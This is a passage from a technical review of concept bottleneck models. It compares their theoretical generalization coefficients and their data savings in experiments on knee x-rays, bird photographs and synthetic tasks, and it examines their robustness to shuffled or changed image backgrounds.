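For the same network without concept labels, Hayashi and Sawada use an earlier formula by Aoyagi and Watanabe. It requires the rank of the true matrix $A_0B_0$, which is one here as long as the label depends on the input at all. The coefficient is then

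$$\lambda = \frac{KM + 1\cdot(N-K)}{2} = \frac{5 + 15}{2} = 10.$$

The coefficient is half of 20 because the network is equivalent to a linear regression. Its predictions depend only on the 20 entries of $AB$, and the other 85 dimensions of the weights don't affect them. If the label were unrelated to the input, the rank would be zero and the coefficient would be only 2.5.

The Bayesian and least-squares analyses give the same result for this network. A KL error of $10/n$ corresponds to an excess squared error of $20/n$ times the noise variance, which matches Koh and colleagues' formula for a standard model with 20 inputs and a large training set. The apparent disagreement must therefore come from how the two analyses measure the CBM's error.

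### Separating the label from the concepts

The CBM's coefficient has two parts:

$$52.5 = \frac{KN}{2} + \frac{MK}{2} = 50 + 2.5.$$

The 50 comes from the 100 weights of the concept predictor, and the 2.5 from the five weights of the label predictor. Hayashi and Sawada's error is the KL divergence for the label and concepts together, so a CBM that predicts the label correctly but gets a concept wrong still has an error. The error for the network without concept labels covers only the label, because its middle layer is not compared with concept labels. The 52.5 is therefore the error on six quantities, while the 10 is the error on one.

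The CBM's error on the label alone follows from Hayashi and Sawada's model, though they do not work it out. If the concept labels contain no noise, the concept predictor is soon exact, and only the five label weights remain uncertain. The error on the label is then $2.5/n$, a quarter of the $10/n$ without concept labels. Koh and colleagues' ratio of excess errors is also a quarter in this case, because it reduces to the number of concepts divided by the number of inputs, 5/20.

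Noisy concept labels make the concept predictor less exact, and its mistakes carry over to the label. Let the concept noise have variance $\sigma_C^2$ and the label noise variance 1, and let the squares of the label weights sum to one, as Koh and colleagues assume. A calculation from Hayashi and Sawada's model then gives a label error of

$$\frac{1}{2n}\left[K + (N-K)\,\frac{\sigma_C^2}{1+\sigma_C^2}\right].$$

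The concepts respond to $K$ directions in the space of inputs. The model can learn how strongly the label depends on these directions only from the label itself, which explains the $K$. The other $N - K$ directions affect neither the concepts nor the label. Concept labels help the model learn to ignore these directions, and they help more when they are less noisy.

Dividing by the error without concept labels, $N/(2n)$, gives

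$$\frac{K/N + \sigma_C^2}{1 + \sigma_C^2},$$

which is exactly Koh and colleagues' upper bound on the ratio, with label noise of variance 1. The match is closer than one might expect, because in their model the noise in the concepts passes on to the label, and in Hayashi and Sawada's it does not. With $\sigma_C^2 = 0.1$ the ratio is about 0.32, and with $\sigma_C^2 = 1$ it is 0.625. Throughout this range the combined coefficient stays at 52.5, since the KL divergence measures each error relative to its own noise. It therefore can't register the benefit of cleaner concept labels.

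Which analysis to use depends on what the model is for. If a clinic needs only the arthritis grade, the least-squares ratio is the right measure, and concept labels save data. If radiologists will also read and correct the predicted findings, errors in those findings matter too, and the coefficient of 52.5 describes how much data the whole task takes. But a standard model can't do that task, so comparing 52.5 with its coefficient of 10 doesn't show that concept labels increase the amount of data needed.

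### Comparing models that both predict concepts

The multitask model predicts the same six quantities as the CBM, so comparing their combined errors is fair. For the same example, with $H = 5$ units in the multitask model's shared layer, Hayashi and Sawada's theorem gives 52.5, the same value as for the CBM. The multitask model has 130 weights with 25 redundant dimensions, which leaves 105 effective parameters, as in the CBM. Forcing the label to pass through the concepts therefore neither raises nor lowers the combined error here.

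More shared units make the multitask model slightly worse. Its coefficient is 53 with six units and 55 with ten, and it levels off at 60. Six separate regressions on 20 inputs have the same coefficient, so the outputs no longer gain from sharing a layer.

When concepts overlap, the multitask model can do better than the CBM. If the five concepts are different mixtures of just two underlying findings, the multitask model with five shared units has a coefficient of 30, compared with 51 for the CBM (52.5 by the published formula). This is because the CBM has to learn 20 weights for each concept separately, while the multitask model can learn the two findings and reuse them. Such overlap is plausible in practice. For example, several of the ten knee findings describe bone spurs at neighboring places in the same joint.

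### Supervising only some of the concepts

In a partial CBM, some units of the bottleneck have concept labels and the rest are free to learn whatever helps predict the final label. Hayashi and Sawada (2024), in *Upper Bound of Bayesian Generalization Error in Partial Concept Bottleneck Model (CBM)*, prove that a partial CBM's coefficient is at most the sum of the coefficients of an unsupervised network made of the free units and a CBM made of the supervised ones. If two of the five concepts have labels, the bound is $10 + 21 = 31$, well below the full CBM's 52.5. They conclude that partial CBMs generalize better than full ones, and suggest using the result to decide how many concepts to label.

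They also note that the two models have different numbers of observed variables. The partial CBM has only two concepts to get wrong instead of five, so the coefficient can fall simply because the task is smaller.

We can again calculate the error on the label alone, assuming the label depends on something the two supervised concepts miss. The free units can represent any linear combination of the inputs, so the labels alone have to determine all 20 entries of $AB$, just as they do without concept labels. Adding the 40 weights of the two supervised concepts gives 60 effective parameters and a coefficient of 30, slightly below the bound.

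| Concepts with labels | Coefficient for label and labeled concepts | Coefficient for the label alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| Two of five | 30 | 10 |
| All five | 52.5 | 2.5 to 10, depending on concept noise |

When only the label is considered, the ranking of the partial and full CBM reverses. In this example, concept labels bring a saving only when every unit has one. Labeling two concepts brings none, and neither would labeling four, because even one free unit can represent any combination of inputs.

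This reversal depends on the assumption that the five concepts are complete. If they are not, the free units of a partial CBM can capture information that the full CBM misses. Hayashi and Sawada cite several experiments in which partial CBMs beat full ones, and incomplete concept sets are one possible reason.

### A bound for concepts that carry less information

A more recent result guarantees an improvement for one type of CBM. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty $\beta\, I(X;C)$ to the training loss, where $I(X;C)$ is the mutual information between the input and the predicted concepts. The penalty is meant to keep details irrelevant to the label out of the concepts.

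Their theorem uses the PAC-Bayes framework, which bounds the error of a randomized model. Training yields a probability distribution $Q$ over the network's weights, and $P$ is a prior distribution chosen before anyone sees the data. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the expected loss on new data satisfies

$$R(Q) \le \hat{R}(Q) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \log(2\sqrt{n}/\delta)}{2n}},$$

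where $\hat{R}(Q)$ is the loss on the $n$ training examples. The further training moves the weights from the prior, the weaker the guarantee. Galliamov and colleagues argue that their penalty keeps $Q$ closer to $P$, and that the bound for the penalized model is therefore lower than the bound for an ordinary CBM.

The theorem does not compare a CBM with a standard model, so it is not evidence about whether concept labels reduce the amount of data needed. Its loss also sums the errors on the label and the concepts, as Hayashi and Sawada's error measure does.

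Even the comparison between the two CBMs rests on strong assumptions. The examples must be independent draws from one fixed distribution, which excludes distribution shift, and training must find the best possible $Q$. The standard PAC-Bayes theorem also requires a bounded loss, but the cross-entropy that Galliamov and colleagues use is unbounded. In the weakest step, which concerns the penalty, they treat a model trained to reduce $I(X;C)$ as if it had been trained to reduce the average of $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ over training sets. They cite a result that $I(X;C)$ is at most this average, but reducing a quantity does not necessarily reduce its upper bound.

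The guarantee also requires a very small penalty weight:

$$\beta < \frac{1}{2\sqrt{2n\,A}}, \qquad A = \mathrm{KL}(Q_{\text{CBM}}\,\|\,P) + \log\frac{2\sqrt{n}}{\delta},$$

where $Q_{\text{CBM}}$ is the distribution that an ordinary CBM learns. With about 6,000 bird photographs and $\delta = 0.05$, the limit is at most 0.0016, and it is lower still if training moves the weights away from the prior. The main experiments use $\beta = 0.5$, which is too large for a training set of any size, since the limit is below 0.43 even for a single example. The smallest value that Galliamov and colleagues report trying is 0.1.

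The penalty may still be useful in practice. On the bird photographs, it raised the accuracy of a jointly trained soft CBM from 70.8% to about 72.7%, but the theorem can't explain this gain. A network trained only on the species labels reached 91.9%.

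## How much data have concept labels saved in experiments?

Koh and colleagues tested data efficiency by retraining their models on random subsets of the knee and bird datasets. On the knee x-rays, a sequentially trained CBM with about 25% of the data did as well as the standard model with all of it. On the bird photographs, concept labels saved hardly any data. Few later experiments both vary the size of the training set and include a standard model, so these two results still make up much of the evidence.

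### Knees and birds

For the knee x-rays, Koh and colleagues split the data by patient, so nobody appeared in both the training and test sets. The training set contained 21,340 images from 2,456 people. Both models started from a network already trained to classify ordinary photographs, and predicted the grade as a number from 0 to 3. With all the training data, the standard model's root mean square error was 0.441 grades and the sequential CBM's was 0.418.

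That difference is only about 5%, but it corresponds to a fourfold difference in data because extra x-rays were barely helping either model by then. If both models approach the same lowest possible error and excess squared error shrinks like $1/n$, as in the linear theory, the standard model's error would level off near 0.41 however many x-rays it was trained on. With a quarter of the training set, its error would be about 0.52, compared with 0.44 for the CBM. On these assumptions, concept labels reduce error much more with 5,000 x-rays than with 20,000.

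Concept labels may reduce the number of x-rays needed more than the number of patients. Each person in the training set contributed almost nine x-rays on average, from two knees and several visits. If Koh and colleagues sampled x-rays rather than people, the quarter they kept still included x-rays from most of the patients. A hospital with a quarter as many patients might see a smaller benefit.

They also reused the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) that had worked best on the full data, because a new search for every model and sample size would have taken too much computing. Small training sets often need different settings, so this may have put either the standard model or the CBM at a disadvantage.

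They sampled the bird photographs within each species to keep all 200 species equally represented. With the full data, the standard model misidentified 17.5% of the test photographs, the joint CBM 19.9% and the sequential CBM 24.3%. The standard and joint models were the most accurate at every sample size, and the joint model was slightly ahead when data were scarce. In the joint model, each bird attribute had a weight of 0.01 relative to the species label, whereas each knee finding had a weight of 1. Training on the species labels could therefore change the bird concepts fairly freely.

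### Why the knees gained more

In the linear theory, concept labels save data by reducing the error from label noise. Arthritis grades are noisy enough for this to matter. Two radiologists graded each x-ray, and a third reviewed it if they disagreed on certain points, such as whether the grade was at least 2. Species labels are presumably much less noisy, so concept labels have less error to reduce.

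The number of concepts also matters, mainly because it affects how many weights the label predictor must learn. For knees, the predictor uses about 3,000 weights to turn ten findings into a numerical grade, and it learns them from 21,340 x-rays. For birds, it needs 22,400 weights to connect 112 attributes to 200 species, and it has only about 6,000 photographs to learn from. The knee findings also come close to defining the grade, whereas species aren't defined by these 112 attributes. An incomplete concept set would explain why the sequential CBM still trails on birds when trained on all the data.

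Class-level labels are also a handicap because anyone who knows the species and its list of attributes can fill them in without looking at the photograph. A model can learn from them which species share attributes, but not how one crow differs from another. Training on them penalizes the model for not reporting a black wing that is hidden behind a branch. By contrast, two knees with the same grade can have different findings, so the knee labels help explain why each knee received its grade.

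Labeling each photograph separately would not have solved the problem, because the individual labels are unreliable. Each comes from one online worker who was not a bird expert. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, trained a CBM on the raw labels for 25 of the species, using all 312 original attributes. It identified 39.6% of the birds correctly. When they replaced every predicted attribute with the worker's answer, accuracy rose only to 70.6%.

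The theory fits the knee data less well. In the theory, concepts have an advantage when they are more reliable than the label, yet only one radiologist read most of the findings, while two read the grade. The way the dataset handles missing findings may have helped. Radiologists looked for bone spurs and sclerosis only in participants who had a grade of at least 2 in some knee at some visit. For everyone else, Koh and colleagues followed an earlier analysis and set these eight findings to zero. The zeros therefore contain information about the patient's other knee and other visits, which may make them a steadier guide to the grade than a single reading. Some of the saving could come from this extra information rather than from the findings themselves.

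### Counting labels as well as images

A quarter of the knee training set is about 5,300 x-rays. With ten findings and a grade for each, the CBM needs about 59,000 labels, 2.75 times the 21,340 grades that the standard model uses. Two radiologists read the grade and both joint-space measurements, and one read each of the other eight findings, so a full set takes 14 readings per x-ray, compared with two for the grade alone. The CBM therefore needs 1.75 times as many readings as the standard model. The real figure is lower, because nobody read the eight findings that were set to zero.

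Whether the trade pays depends on what an image costs. Let $a$ be the cost of obtaining an image, $g$ the cost of its final label, and $r$ the cost of each of $k$ concept labels. If the CBM needs only a fraction $q$ of the images, it is cheaper when

$$k\,r < \left(\frac{1}{q} - 1\right)(a + g).$$

For the knees, $q = 1/4$, so labeling all ten findings must cost less than three times as much as obtaining and grading an x-ray. If the x-rays are already available for free, each finding must cost less than 0.3 times as much as a grade. If obtaining an x-ray costs ten times as much as grading it, each finding can cost up to 3.3 times as much as a grade.

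Using concept labels to train on fewer examples also makes sense when someone has already recorded the concepts for another reason. A clinic that wants to read and correct the predicted findings needs concept labels anyway, so any reduction in the number of x-rays needed takes no extra labeling.

The cost of class-level labels does not grow with the number of images. Workers gave roughly 1.9 million attribute labels for the bird training photographs, but the majority vote reduced these to a table of 200 species by 112 attributes. An expert with a field guide could fill in those 22,400 entries directly. That would make concept supervision much cheaper, but on the birds it saved too few photographs to do much to offset even this smaller cost.

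### Learning from one or a few examples

Concepts have a longer history in few-shot learning. *Concept Learners for Few-Shot Learning* (Cao, Brbić and Leskovec, 2020) built on the prototypical network, which turns each image into a list of numbers, averages the lists for each class into a prototype, and assigns a new image to the class with the nearest prototype. Their method compares images with prototypes separately for each concept and adds up the distances.

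Their concepts are parts of the input rather than labeled attributes. For birds, they used small boxes around 15 body parts, such as the beak. For mouse cells, they used 190 sets of genes that biologists had grouped by function, and for news articles, groups of related words. Unlike a CBM, the method also needs the positions of the body parts in every new bird photograph.

With one example per class, the concepts raised accuracy on birds from 57.1% to 67.9%. An ensemble of ordinary prototypical networks achieved nearly two thirds of that gain without concepts, reaching 64.0%. On the mouse cells, the ensemble achieved a smaller share of the gain. Accuracy was 64.5% for one network, 67.2% for the ensemble and 79.4% with the gene sets.

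Even there, the biologists' knowledge contributed little. When Cao and colleagues drew sets of genes at random and kept the most useful ones, accuracy fell by only about 2%. On birds, using parts that a program had located automatically gave 64.8% accuracy, hardly more than the ensemble. Most of the benefit seems to come from comparing inputs piece by piece, whether or not the pieces have names. Earlier work by Tokmakov and colleagues, which used attribute labels for each class, is closer to concept supervision and also reported better few-shot classification.

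*V2C-CBM* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares few-shot models with and without concepts. All the models use CLIP, a network trained on images paired with text. The model without concepts is a linear classifier on CLIP's image features. LaBo, an earlier system, first scores each image against descriptions of the classes written by the language model GPT-3. The paper's own system, also called V2C-CBM, uses common words instead. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

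| Labeled images per class | No concepts | LaBo | V2C-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8 | 63.0 | 57.8 |
| 2 | 65.3 | 67.7 | 64.0 |
| 4 | 72.3 | 71.5 | 71.1 |
| 8 | 77.1 | 75.1 | 75.8 |
| 16 | 81.6 | 79.3 | 79.7 |
| All | 86.9 | 85.2 | 85.6 |

Interpolating between the rows suggests that the classifier without concepts would need about 1.8 images per class to match LaBo with one, and about 2.5 to match LaBo with two. With four or more images per class, the classifier without concepts outperforms LaBo. The linear theory predicts this kind of crossover when concepts are incomplete, although here it comes very early.

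Much of the early advantage probably comes from GPT-3, whose descriptions already connect each class name to suitable concepts. He and colleagues found that building such connections into the starting weights helped when there were only one or two images per class. The theory of extra labels in *CoT Information* also predicts a gain when somebody supplies the label rule in advance. Nobody labeled concepts in LaBo's images, so its saving is only indirect evidence about human concept labels.

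*Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a larger saving. A new concept model trained on 10% of an image dataset matched an older one trained on all of it. Both models use concepts, so the tenfold saving comes from a better design rather than from using concepts.

### Tests on synthetic data

Skirzyński and colleagues create artificial tasks in which they know the true concepts and the rule that produces the label. They keep the training set at one size, so their results show which model does better with limited data, but not how many examples concepts save. The results also allow a closer look at why one model does better.

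One task is to sort drawings of robots into two types by features such as the shape of the head and feet. With 3,800 training images, a standard network classified 88% of the test robots correctly. A CBM with seven concepts from the true rule reached 84.5%, and one with an incomplete set of concepts reached 77.6%. The theory would predict little benefit here because the class labels contain almost no noise (a model given every feature would be right 99% of the time).

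The training procedure also causes problems for the CBM. Its label predictor learns from true concepts, including whether a robot has knees, but the concept predictor can't reliably detect knees in the low-resolution images. The label predictor then relies on these predictions as heavily as if they were true labels. When Skirzyński and colleagues forced it to ignore knees, the CBM became more accurate. Sequential training might have avoided the problem.

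The incomplete set fails in another way, by replacing the general distinction between pointy and flat feet with six specific foot shapes that occur in the training data. The test data contain four more shapes, found on 40% of the robots, for which all six concepts are false. Even with every concept corrected, the CBM classifies only 77% of the robots with new foot shapes correctly, compared with 92% of the others.

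The CBM looks far better on the other task, checking completed Sudoku boards. Each of the 27 concepts is whether one row, column or block contains every digit exactly once, and a board is valid only if all 27 hold. The models could leave uncertain boards to a person, with a target of 99% accuracy on the rest. After training on 600 boards, the CBM handled 79.8% of the test boards itself, and the standard network handled 2.6%.

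The CBM's advantage may not come entirely from concept labels. Its network pools the digits by row, column and block before it predicts anything, so the structure of the game is built in. The standard network has to learn that structure with general-purpose layers that process small neighborhoods of the grid. Testing a network with the same pooling but no concept labels would show how much the labels themselves contribute.

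Another Sudoku experiment supports the theory more directly because it tests the case in which the least-squares ratio predicts the largest saving, with clean concepts and a noisy label. Skirzyński and colleagues flipped up to 30% of the "valid" and "invalid" labels in the training data and left the concept labels unchanged. At the highest noise level, the standard network lost about 20 percentage points of accuracy and the CBM lost about five. When they gave the CBM the rule for combining the concepts, it lost no accuracy because it had nothing to learn from the noisy labels.

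### Labeling concepts in only some of the images

Several studies from 2026 report good results with concept labels on 1%, 5% or 10% of the training images. Every image still has its final label, but an expert labels the concepts in fewer images. This is a different saving from the 25% for the knees. The studies mostly test how accurate or trustworthy the concepts remain.

In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) spread a few expert labels to other images that an image–text model represents similarly. With labels on as little as 1% of the images, their concepts were more accurate than those of CBMs that rely on an image–text model alone. In *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026) labeled concepts and marked their locations in 5% of the images. Their model was better than twelve other concept models at basing each concept on the right part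 of the image. Its classification accuracy was within 1.6 percentage points of the same model's accuracy with full annotation, which suggests that most of the concept labels added little to classification accuracy.

Ma and Gilhuijs (2026), in *Less Annotation, More Interpretation*, found something similar in cancer imaging. They trained CBMs to tell malignant from benign findings using concepts such as the shape and margin of a mass. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. For breast masses, ordinary CBMs trained with concept labels for 0% to 20% of patients had an average AUC of only 0.585 on the concepts, but 0.819 on the diagnosis. Their concept units were evidently passing on information about malignancy without representing the concepts they were named for.

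Their own method adds prior knowledge of how common each concept is in benign and malignant cases. With concept labels for 10% of patients, it reached a concept AUC of 0.741 on breast masses, compared with 0.619 for an ordinary CBM. On calcifications the two models scored 0.787 and 0.650, and on lung nodules 0.642 and 0.597. Diagnostic performance stayed close to that of a model without concepts.

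These results relied on more annotation than the 10% suggests, because Ma and Gilhuijs calculated the prior knowledge from the concept labels of the training patients in general, not just the 10%. When they used rough estimates from radiology instead, the average concept AUC for breast masses in the 0–20% range was 0.681, compared with 0.716 for the calculated priors and 0.585 for the ordinary CBM. Most of the improvement therefore remained without the extra labels. But none of these experiments reduced the number of diagnosed patients, so they don't show whether a few concept labels would also let a model learn from fewer images.

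## Do concept models withstand changed backgrounds?

In the best-known test, changed backgrounds hurt CBMs less than a standard model, but the CBMs still misclassified almost half of the birds. Koh and colleagues ran this test in 2020 on TravelingBirds, a dataset they built for it. Later tests with other planted cues mostly found smaller gaps between CBMs and standard models. A newer network trained without concept labels also beats the 2020 CBMs on TravelingBirds.

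### The TravelingBirds test

To make TravelingBirds, Koh and colleagues cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a picture from Places, a large collection of scenes sorted into categories. In the training set, each of the 200 species has its own randomly chosen category. Black-billed cuckoos, for instance, always appear on forest paths. For the test set, the researchers shuffled the pairings, so the cuckoos appear in coffee shops and another species appears on forest paths. This is harsher than the usual version of Waterbirds, because a model trained on TravelingBirds never sees exceptions to the pairings, while the Waterbirds training set includes a few birds on the "wrong" background.

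The table compares errors on the shuffled backgrounds with those of the same kinds of model trained and tested on the original photographs.

| Model | Species error, original | Species error, shuffled | Concept error, original | Concept error, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17.5% | 62.7% | – | – |
| Joint CBM | 19.9% | 48.2% | 3.1% | 6.9% |
| Sequential CBM | 24.3% | 49.6% | 3.4% | 7.2% |
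| Independent CBM | 24.0% | 48.2% | 3.4% | 7.2% |

The standard model has the lowest error of the four on the original photographs and the highest on the shuffled ones. Its error rises by 45 percentage points when the backgrounds are shuffled, while the CBMs' errors rise by 24 to 28 points. On the shuffled photographs, the CBMs' errors are 13 to 15 points lower than the standard model's, a difference far larger than the variation between training runs.

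Shuffling the backgrounds probably raises every model's error by more than these differences. A better baseline would be the error of a model trained on TravelingBirds and tested on new birds shown against the backgrounds paired with their species in training. Those backgrounds help the model identify the species, so its error would probably be lower than on the original photographs.

A concept error of 7% is only about three percentage points lower than a model would get by always answering "absent". That model's error would be around 10%, because there are about nine negative labels for every positive one. Across 112 concepts, 7% means about eight mistakes per photograph, compared with about four on the original photographs.

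With changed backgrounds, a concept predictor that used only the background would list the attributes of the wrong species. If each concept occurs in a tenth of the species, two random species disagree on $2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 18\%$ of concepts, which would be its approximate error. The CBMs' concept errors rise about a quarter of the way from their original level to this figure. Some of the increase may occur because pasted birds are harder to see, but it would be surprising if the backgrounds had no influence on the predicted concepts.

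### Does sharing concepts protect a model?

Koh and colleagues attribute the CBMs' lead to the sharing of concepts among species, which dilutes a concept's link with any one background. To put a number on this dilution, suppose that there are $K$ equally common species and that $m$ of them have a certain concept. The correlation between the concept and the background of one of those $m$ species is

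$$\sqrt{\frac{K-m}{m(K-1)}}.$$

If a concept is found in 20 of 200 species, its correlation with the background of any one of those species is about 0.21. If it is found in only ten species, the fewest that Koh and colleagues allowed, the correlation is 0.31. The correlation between a species and its own background is 1.0.

However, a network can use all the backgrounds together. The bird concepts have class-level labels, as *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) points out, so in the TravelingBirds training set the scene reveals the species, and the species determines every concept label. Let $B_s$ be 1 if a photograph has the background of species $s$ and 0 otherwise. If $S$ is the set of species with black wings, the label for "black wing" is

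$$c = \sum_{s \in S} B_s$$

in every training photograph. Someone who saw only the scenery, with the bird blacked out, could in principle fill in all 112 concepts without a mistake. A concept predictor could do the same, and held-out photographs with the same pairing would not expose it.

So the CBMs' advantage must come from what is easy for a network to learn, since it can't come from missing information. To predict "black wing" from the scenery, a network must learn to associate it with 20 unrelated kinds of place, each seen in only about 30 training photographs. A detector for black wings works on all 600 or so. Training adjusts a network in small steps that reduce its average error, which should favor a feature that helps with 600 photographs over one that helps with 30. When the network predicts species directly, the bird's features have no such advantage, because the forest path and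 the cuckoo's markings identify the same 30 photographs, and the path may well be easier to recognize.

This account is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. A direct test would vary the number of species that share a concept and check whether predictions of widely shared concepts lose less accuracy when the backgrounds are shuffled. Labeling each photograph separately would also help, because two cuckoos on forest paths could then have different concept labels, and the scenery would no longer determine those labels.

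The random pairing also makes dilution stronger than it would be in nature, where species that share attributes often share a habitat. Suppose 20 of 200 species have webbed feet, and all 20 live on water, along with ten other species. A water background then correlates much more strongly with the webbed-feet concept (0.79) than with the label of any one of these species (0.17).

Koh and colleagues call TravelingBirds a toy experiment. They expect CBMs to be more robust when the label is more closely tied to artifacts of the training data than the concepts are. Whether that holds depends on both the concepts and the shift. Their TravelingBirds results omit the multitask model, which had the lowest error on the original photographs, at 16.2%. We therefore can't tell from this test whether the bottleneck matters or the extra labels alone would have been enough.

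### Colored backgrounds and planted numbers

A plain color is an even simpler cue than a type of scene. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou (2023), in *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models*, placed the same birds on colored backgrounds, with one randomly generated color per species. In training, each bird had an 80% chance of appearing on its species' color. They tested the models once with that chance still at 80% and once with it reduced to 30%.

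| Model | Accuracy, 80% link | Accuracy, 30% link |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.9% | 27.7% |
| Independent CBM | 81.1% | 30.9% |
| Sequential CBM | 81.2% | 30.8% |
| Joint CBM | 83.6% | 32.9% |
| Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou's model | 85.8% | 36.2% |

All the concept models did better than the standard model when the link weakened, but the three ordinary CBMs led by only three to five points. Results varied by two to three points between runs, so the leads of the independent and sequential CBMs could be due to chance.

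The absolute scores are more worrying because they suggest that the independent and sequential CBMs relied largely on background color, as the standard model did. If the percentages are the shares of birds shown on their species' background color, a model that identified species by that color alone would score about 80% in the first test and 30% in the second. Both CBMs scored within about one percentage point of these figures, though they could have done so in other ways.

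The scores under the 80% link support the same conclusion. On the original photographs, Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou's standard model was right 82.3% of the time and their independent CBM 76.0%. Adding the colors raised these figures by 4.6 and 5.1 points, so the CBM gained at least as much as the standard model. Removing the clutter behind the birds may account for part of both gains.

The small advantage fits the idea that CBMs are protected only when the planted cue is hard to learn. A network can detect a uniform color from almost any part of the image, but to recognize a coffee shop it has to learn what coffee shops look like.

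Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou's own model does best. While it learns the concepts, it also learns to predict the species directly from the same shared layers, and a penalty keeps the representations of different concepts apart. The final prediction still uses only the concepts.

They ran a similar test in which models had to tell men from women in photographs of faces. Blond hair was associated with women in training, and the shifted test contained more blond men. The standard model was right 76.3% of the time, the independent CBM 76.2%, the sequential CBM 76.1% and the joint CBM 80.1%. Only the joint CBM beat the standard model, so the bottleneck alone can't explain its advantage.

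In *Cross-Modal Conceptualization in Bottleneck Models*, Alukaev, Kiselev and colleagues (2023) used the most direct cue. They printed the number of the correct class in the upper left corner of every training image and left it out at test time. Their concept model learns its concepts from text that accompanies the images, such as radiology reports, and uses only the image after training. They measured performance by the F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases that it finds.

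Without the number, the concept model outscored the standard model by 0.04 on drawings of simple shapes, 0.01 on birds and 0.02 on chest x-rays. These leads are small, but when the researchers trained both models on clean images, the standard model led by 0.04, 0.05 and 0.03. The planted number therefore lowered the standard model's score by 0.05 to 0.08 more than it lowered the concept model's.

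This is only indirect evidence about concept supervision. The model finds its own concepts with the help of text, although the text for the birds was generated from the attribute labels. The comparison also leaves out ordinary CBMs. A missing number is a milder problem than a shuffled background, because it removes a clue but doesn't mislead the model.

### Newer models on TravelingBirds

Several later results on TravelingBirds are much better than those from 2020, both with and without concept labels.

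| Model | Concept labels in training | Accuracy, shuffled backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, 2020 | No | 37.3% |
| CBMs, 2020 | Yes | 50.4–51.8% |
| Energy-based CBM, 2024 | Yes | 58.4% |
| ConvNeXt-tiny | No | 59.5% |
| ConvNeXt-tiny with learned masks, 2025 | No | 77.4% |

The energy-based model, from *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), learns how well concepts and labels fit together, which can help it correct a concept that doesn't match the others. The paper copies its comparison figures from Koh and colleagues, so some of the gain over the older CBMs may come from other differences in the networks or their training.

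The energy-based model's results also suggest that concept predictors tend to make many mistakes on the same photograph. The model predicts 94.5% of the 112 concepts correctly on average, and it gets all of them right on 41.6% of the photographs. If its mistakes were independent, that second figure would be only about 0.2%. Instead, the mistakes are concentrated in the remaining photographs, which average about ten each. An unfamiliar pairing of bird and background could explain this by sometimes causing errors on many concepts at once, but so could a bird that is hard to see.

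The last two rows come from *AIM* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2025). ConvNeXt-tiny is a more modern image network than Inception-v3, which Koh and colleagues used for birds. Both networks had learned to classify ordinary photographs before they were trained on birds. Without concept labels, ConvNeXt-tiny outperforms the 2020 CBMs by about eight points and the 2020 standard model by 22 points. Concept labels had added at most 14.5 points to the standard model's score.

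Alshami and colleagues then added small modules that learn which parts of an image to keep. During training, the modules gradually had to discard more of the image until about a quarter was left. They learned only from the species labels, without any data on where the bird was. Accuracy rose to 77.4%, compared with 88.7% for the same design trained and tested on the original photographs.

The researchers conjecture that a network that can keep only a few regions will keep those that generalize best. But in the TravelingBirds training set, the background identifies the species perfectly, so using the bird instead does not help the network fit the training labels. As with the CBMs, the benefit must come from what the design makes easy to learn. The masks provide this benefit without the work of labeling concepts.

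These results don't settle whether concept labels would still help a modern network. Testing this would require training a CBM and a standard model, both built on the same recent network, on the same TravelingBirds images. The 2020 gap still holds for the networks of its time, but it is no longer evidence that CBMs are the more robust choice in practice. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) compares a standard classifier and a concept model, both built on ResNet-50, and reports no consistent gain in robustness from the bottleneck, but it tested geometric and semantic changes to the images, not shuffled backgrounds.

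Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used TravelingBirds to compare concept models, including their own MixCEM, which lets information from the image bypass the concepts when it seems reliable. With all 112 concepts, a probabilistic CBM that represents each concept the same way for every image did better than MixCEM on the shuffled backgrounds. With only a quarter of the concepts, MixCEM was more accurate than the other models they highlight, both when backgrounds were paired with birds as in training and when they were shuffled.

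They suggest that fixed representations help because they block information unrelated to the concepts, such as backgrounds. But when the concept set is incomplete, blocking other information lowers accuracy. On the original photographs, an ordinary CBM with a quarter of the concepts was right only 56.5% of the time, compared with 74.5% for MixCEM. A strict bottleneck is therefore most useful against changed backgrounds when the concept set is nearly complete.

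### New backgrounds after ordinary training

TravelingBirds has a perfect correlation between species and background. More often, a model is trained on ordinary photographs and then used on photographs with unfamiliar backgrounds. In *Towards Robust and Reliable Concept Representations*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained concept models on the original bird photographs and tested them on the same kinds of birds against random scenes from Places.

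When the backgrounds changed, a soft CBM fell from 74.2% to 59.0%, and a hard one from 72.5% to 56.2%. A concept embedding model (CEM), which represents each concept by a list of numbers that can carry extra information, fell from 79.0% to 60.2%. Its lead over the soft CBM shrank from almost five points on ordinary photographs to about one point on the new backgrounds, so much of the extra information it used evidently depended on the background.

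Replacing the background with plain black lowered scores almost as much, to 59.1% for the soft CBM and 62.1% for the CEM. A black background contains no misleading scenery, so this drop must have another cause. The models may have relied on the natural habitat as a clue, or the sharp outlines of the cut-out birds may have made them harder to recognize. Cai and colleagues' model, which is designed to separate features relevant to the concepts from the rest, scored 64.1% on the random scenes and 65.0% on black.

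*Bridging Vision and Language Concepts through Optimal Transport Semantic Flow* (2026) reports larger drops when randomly colored noise replaces the background. An ordinary CBM fell from 78.3% to 30.1% and a CEM from 80.4% to 40.2%. DOT-CBM, an earlier design that matches concepts to individual image patches, fell only from 85.3% to 67.5%, and the paper's own model fell from 89.9% to 82.0%. All four models use concepts, so a concept layer alone does not guarantee that a model will withstand changed backgrounds.

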